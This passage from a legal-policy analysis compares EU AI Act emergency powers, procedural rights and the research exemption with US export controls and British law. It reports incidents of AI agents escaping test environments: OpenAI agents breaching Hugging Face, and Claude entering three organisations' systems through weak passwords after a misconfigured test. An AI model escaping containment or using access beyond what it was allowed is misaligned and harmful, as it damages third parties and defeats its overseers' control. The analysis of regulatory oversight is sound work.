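The AI rules set no maximum length for an interim order and don't require the Commission to specify how long one will run. EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, give the Commission very similar interim powers, but both require each order to run for a specified period, which the Commission can renew.

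A developer could also argue that the Commission gave itself this power. The Act authorises it to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, and a ban on selling a model seems to go beyond that. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already covers withdrawal and that the new rule only lets it act sooner. But requesting a withdrawal, as Article 93 allows, is different from ordering one, and Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim order among the grounds for a fine. So although the EU has a dedicated law, the power an official would use in an emergency has an untested legal basis.

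### What a developer can do about an order

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that the Act's one-sentence general provision on procedural rights applies Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, the system for checking that products such as toys and machines are safe. Under Article 18, officials must state the exact grounds of a measure, send it to the company without delay and explain how to challenge it. Before taking a measure, they must give the company at least 10 working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, they must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

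The urgency condition for interim measures closely follows the wording of that exception, so the Commission would probably impose them before hearing the developer. Its own rules do not describe a hearing on an interim order, so a developer would have to rely on the borrowed provision to get one.

A developer facing a fine has much stronger procedural rights. It has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes, and receives the documents that the findings mention, with confidential passages removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the developer can usually see the unredacted documents in the file, though not the Commission's internal papers. Giving technical experts access is better than admitting only cleared lawyers, but the experts may not discuss what they read with the developer's own engineers.

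These rules on access to the file apply only once the Commission has sent preliminary findings for a fine. A developer that has to withdraw its product, which could cost far more than a fine, would have to rely on the general right to see its own file under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

EU law differs most from American export law in judicial review. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces the Act's statement that the Court of Justice of the European Union can review every Commission decision made under the Act. A developer normally has two months to ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul a decision. The grounds include lack of authority, a serious procedural fault, and misuse of powers, which means using a power for a purpose other than the one the law gave it for. Retaliation against a critic would be a misuse of powers, although a company would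 need strong evidence of the motive.

EU judges can cancel, reduce or increase fines. They can annul an order to withdraw a model but not rewrite it, and they usually give the Commission some latitude on complicated technical questions. They can also award damages if the Commission seriously broke the law, which American judges cannot do under the Administrative Procedure Act.

Suing does not suspend the order, so a developer that wants it suspended must apply to the court's president. The test resembles the one for an American preliminary injunction, but the developer has to show only an arguable case, not that it will probably win. Lost sales rarely count as irreparable harm. The president can suspend a measure provisionally within days, but a considered ruling takes longer. Amazon applied in July 2023 for relief from some of its duties under the Digital Services Act, won partial relief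 in late September, and lost it on appeal the following March.

Customers have fewer options. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* points out that a business that builds a product on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the Act. The business has no matching right to complain that the Commission has taken the model off the market. To sue, it would generally have to show that the decision concerned it directly and individually, which is difficult when thousands of other customers are in the same position.

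### The June order under EU law

One way to compare the EU regime with the June order is to suppose that the Commission had these powers on 12 June and had received Amazon's report.

| | US order of 12 June | EU request to withdraw | EU interim order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | "Necessary and appropriate" | An urgent risk of serious damage, and an apparent breach |
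| Reasons for the developer | No "specific details", by Anthropic's account | The exact grounds | The exact grounds |
| Hearing beforehand | Telephone calls | At least 10 working days | None if the case is too urgent |
| Review outside the agency | Very limited | EU courts | EU courts |
| Reach | Every foreign person | The EU market | The EU market |
| End date | None | None required | None required |

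If the Commission had written to Anthropic that Friday, the 10 working days would have ended on 26 June. The Commission could have requested a withdrawal on Monday 29 June at the earliest, one day before the Commerce Department lifted its controls. The interim order was the only measure the Commission could have taken within days.

To identify a breach, the Commission would then have had to find that Anthropic had apparently assessed the risk badly or done too little to reduce it. The bypass alone would not have been enough, because the Act does not require perfect safeguards. Anthropic could have answered the first charge well by citing the thousands of hours of testing before launch. The second would have depended on how much hacking ability the bypass unlocked, which was disputed.

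The Commission also has little practice at moving fast. In 2019, it used its competition-law power to order interim measures for the first time in 18 years, against the chipmaker Broadcom, and issued the order almost four months after its formal objections. It would presumably act faster if an AI system were breaking into hospitals than it did in a dispute over chip contracts.

Limited staff and access to models also constrain the EU. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to figures in Agence Europe. ZDFheute reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency waited months for access to the models it tests, and attributes the delay to the American export ban. The ban lasted 18 days, so it can explain only part of the delay, but an EU official conceded that the problem could recur. If the US government cuts off foreign access during an emergency, European officials may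 have to judge a model they cannot run.

A European order would be easier to obey than the American one, because it would depend on where a developer offers its service, not on each user's nationality. Under such an order, Anthropic could have closed the service in Europe and kept it open elsewhere. The EU's general proportionality requirement would also push officials towards a repair or a limit on one capability if that would work just as well. But an order confined to the EU market would do little against an attacker outside the EU who used the model to break into a European bank.

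### Questions to Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission's first cases concern agents that escaped test environments, including the one that broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's incidents were less sophisticated. Anthropic's partner Irregular misconfigured a test, so Claude had real internet access when it should have been in a simulation, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Claude then got into the systems of three organisations, partly by exploiting weak passwords.

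On 31 July, two days before the new powers applied, Commission officials said they were already talking to both companies, The Financial Express reported. In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

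The Commission did not name the developers at first. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that they included Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, explained why in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but the Commission still did not know how many incidents there had been or which had happened in Europe, and it had learned of some from the press. A legal duty to report is also of limited use when a company has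 not noticed an incident, and Virkkunen said companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

According to KultureGeek, the replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month but might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the answers. The Commission has not made a finding against either company.

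By then, more than four months had passed since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. That is slow, but OpenAI had ended the test, and nobody has suggested that it put Europe in urgent danger. The companies have also received written questions with a stated legal basis and been given time to answer them, which is more than Anthropic had in June.

Equal treatment is less certain. In October Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission has not explained why the November questions went to only two companies. Those two may have had the most serious incidents.

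Virkkunen has also suggested a standard that is not in the Act. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Act requires the developer to assess and reduce the danger. If officials treated a frank warning as a reason for a ban, developers would have an incentive to stop giving them.

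The Commission may, on the other hand, not use its powers at all. ZDFheute reported that an EU official admitted that dependence on the United States affects enforcement. It also reported in October that nobody in Brussels was discussing a ban on a model. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. A clear statute protects developers from improvised orders, but officials may still be unwilling to enforce it when that means confronting an ally.

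### Whether the research exemption covers an escaped agent

Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to argue that the Act did not apply to these tests. Article 2(8), as reproduced by DATUREX, excludes research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's preamble, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the exclusion to research aimed at making a product. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping.

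An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission will not police testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This position is understandable but has little support in the Act's text, under which coverage depends on whether the developer had released the model, not on where the damage occurred. It is also hard for developers to follow, because a company could not know whether the law covered its test until the test had gone wrong.

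The text excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. That phrase seems to describe deliberate trials outside a laboratory, so it does not easily cover an accident.

The Commission has two better arguments. The first rests on Article 55, which requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may arise from the "development" of their models, as well as from their sale and use. Bloomberg's sources hint at this argument when they say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under it, the Commission could ask whether a company had sensible precautions in place before the test began, which the company can know in advance.

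The other argument depends on when OpenAI began selling GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe. Sol, one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face breach, was public by the time the breach was disclosed. If it was already on sale in Europe during the test, the exemption for work before release would not cover it. The exemption might still cover the unreleased model, and a court would have to decide how to treat an agent that ran on both.

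If the companies win this argument, the AI Act, like some of the American bills, will not cover dangerous models before release. Other laws would still apply, because Article 2(8) requires testing to comply with the rest of EU law, and breaking into computers is a crime in every member state. But a prosecutor can only punish a break-in afterwards and cannot require a safer test environment.

### Britain without an AI law

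Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models and has found serious faults in them, but it cannot order a developer to withdraw a model. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, but the government has indicated that it wants international principles first. Such principles might lead several countries to adopt the same safeguards, which a British law alone could not do. For now, Britain is in roughly the same position as the United States before June, because it has capable testers but no power designed for acting on what they might find.

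In an acute emergency, British ministers would probably also have to use a power that was not written for AI. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or national security. Ministers did not use that power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and applying it to an AI model would raise many of the same questions about its suitability as the export controls did. But the regulations must be proportionate, they lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and they expire after 30 days in any case. The EU's interim order, which the Commission wrote for AI models, has no comparable time limit.
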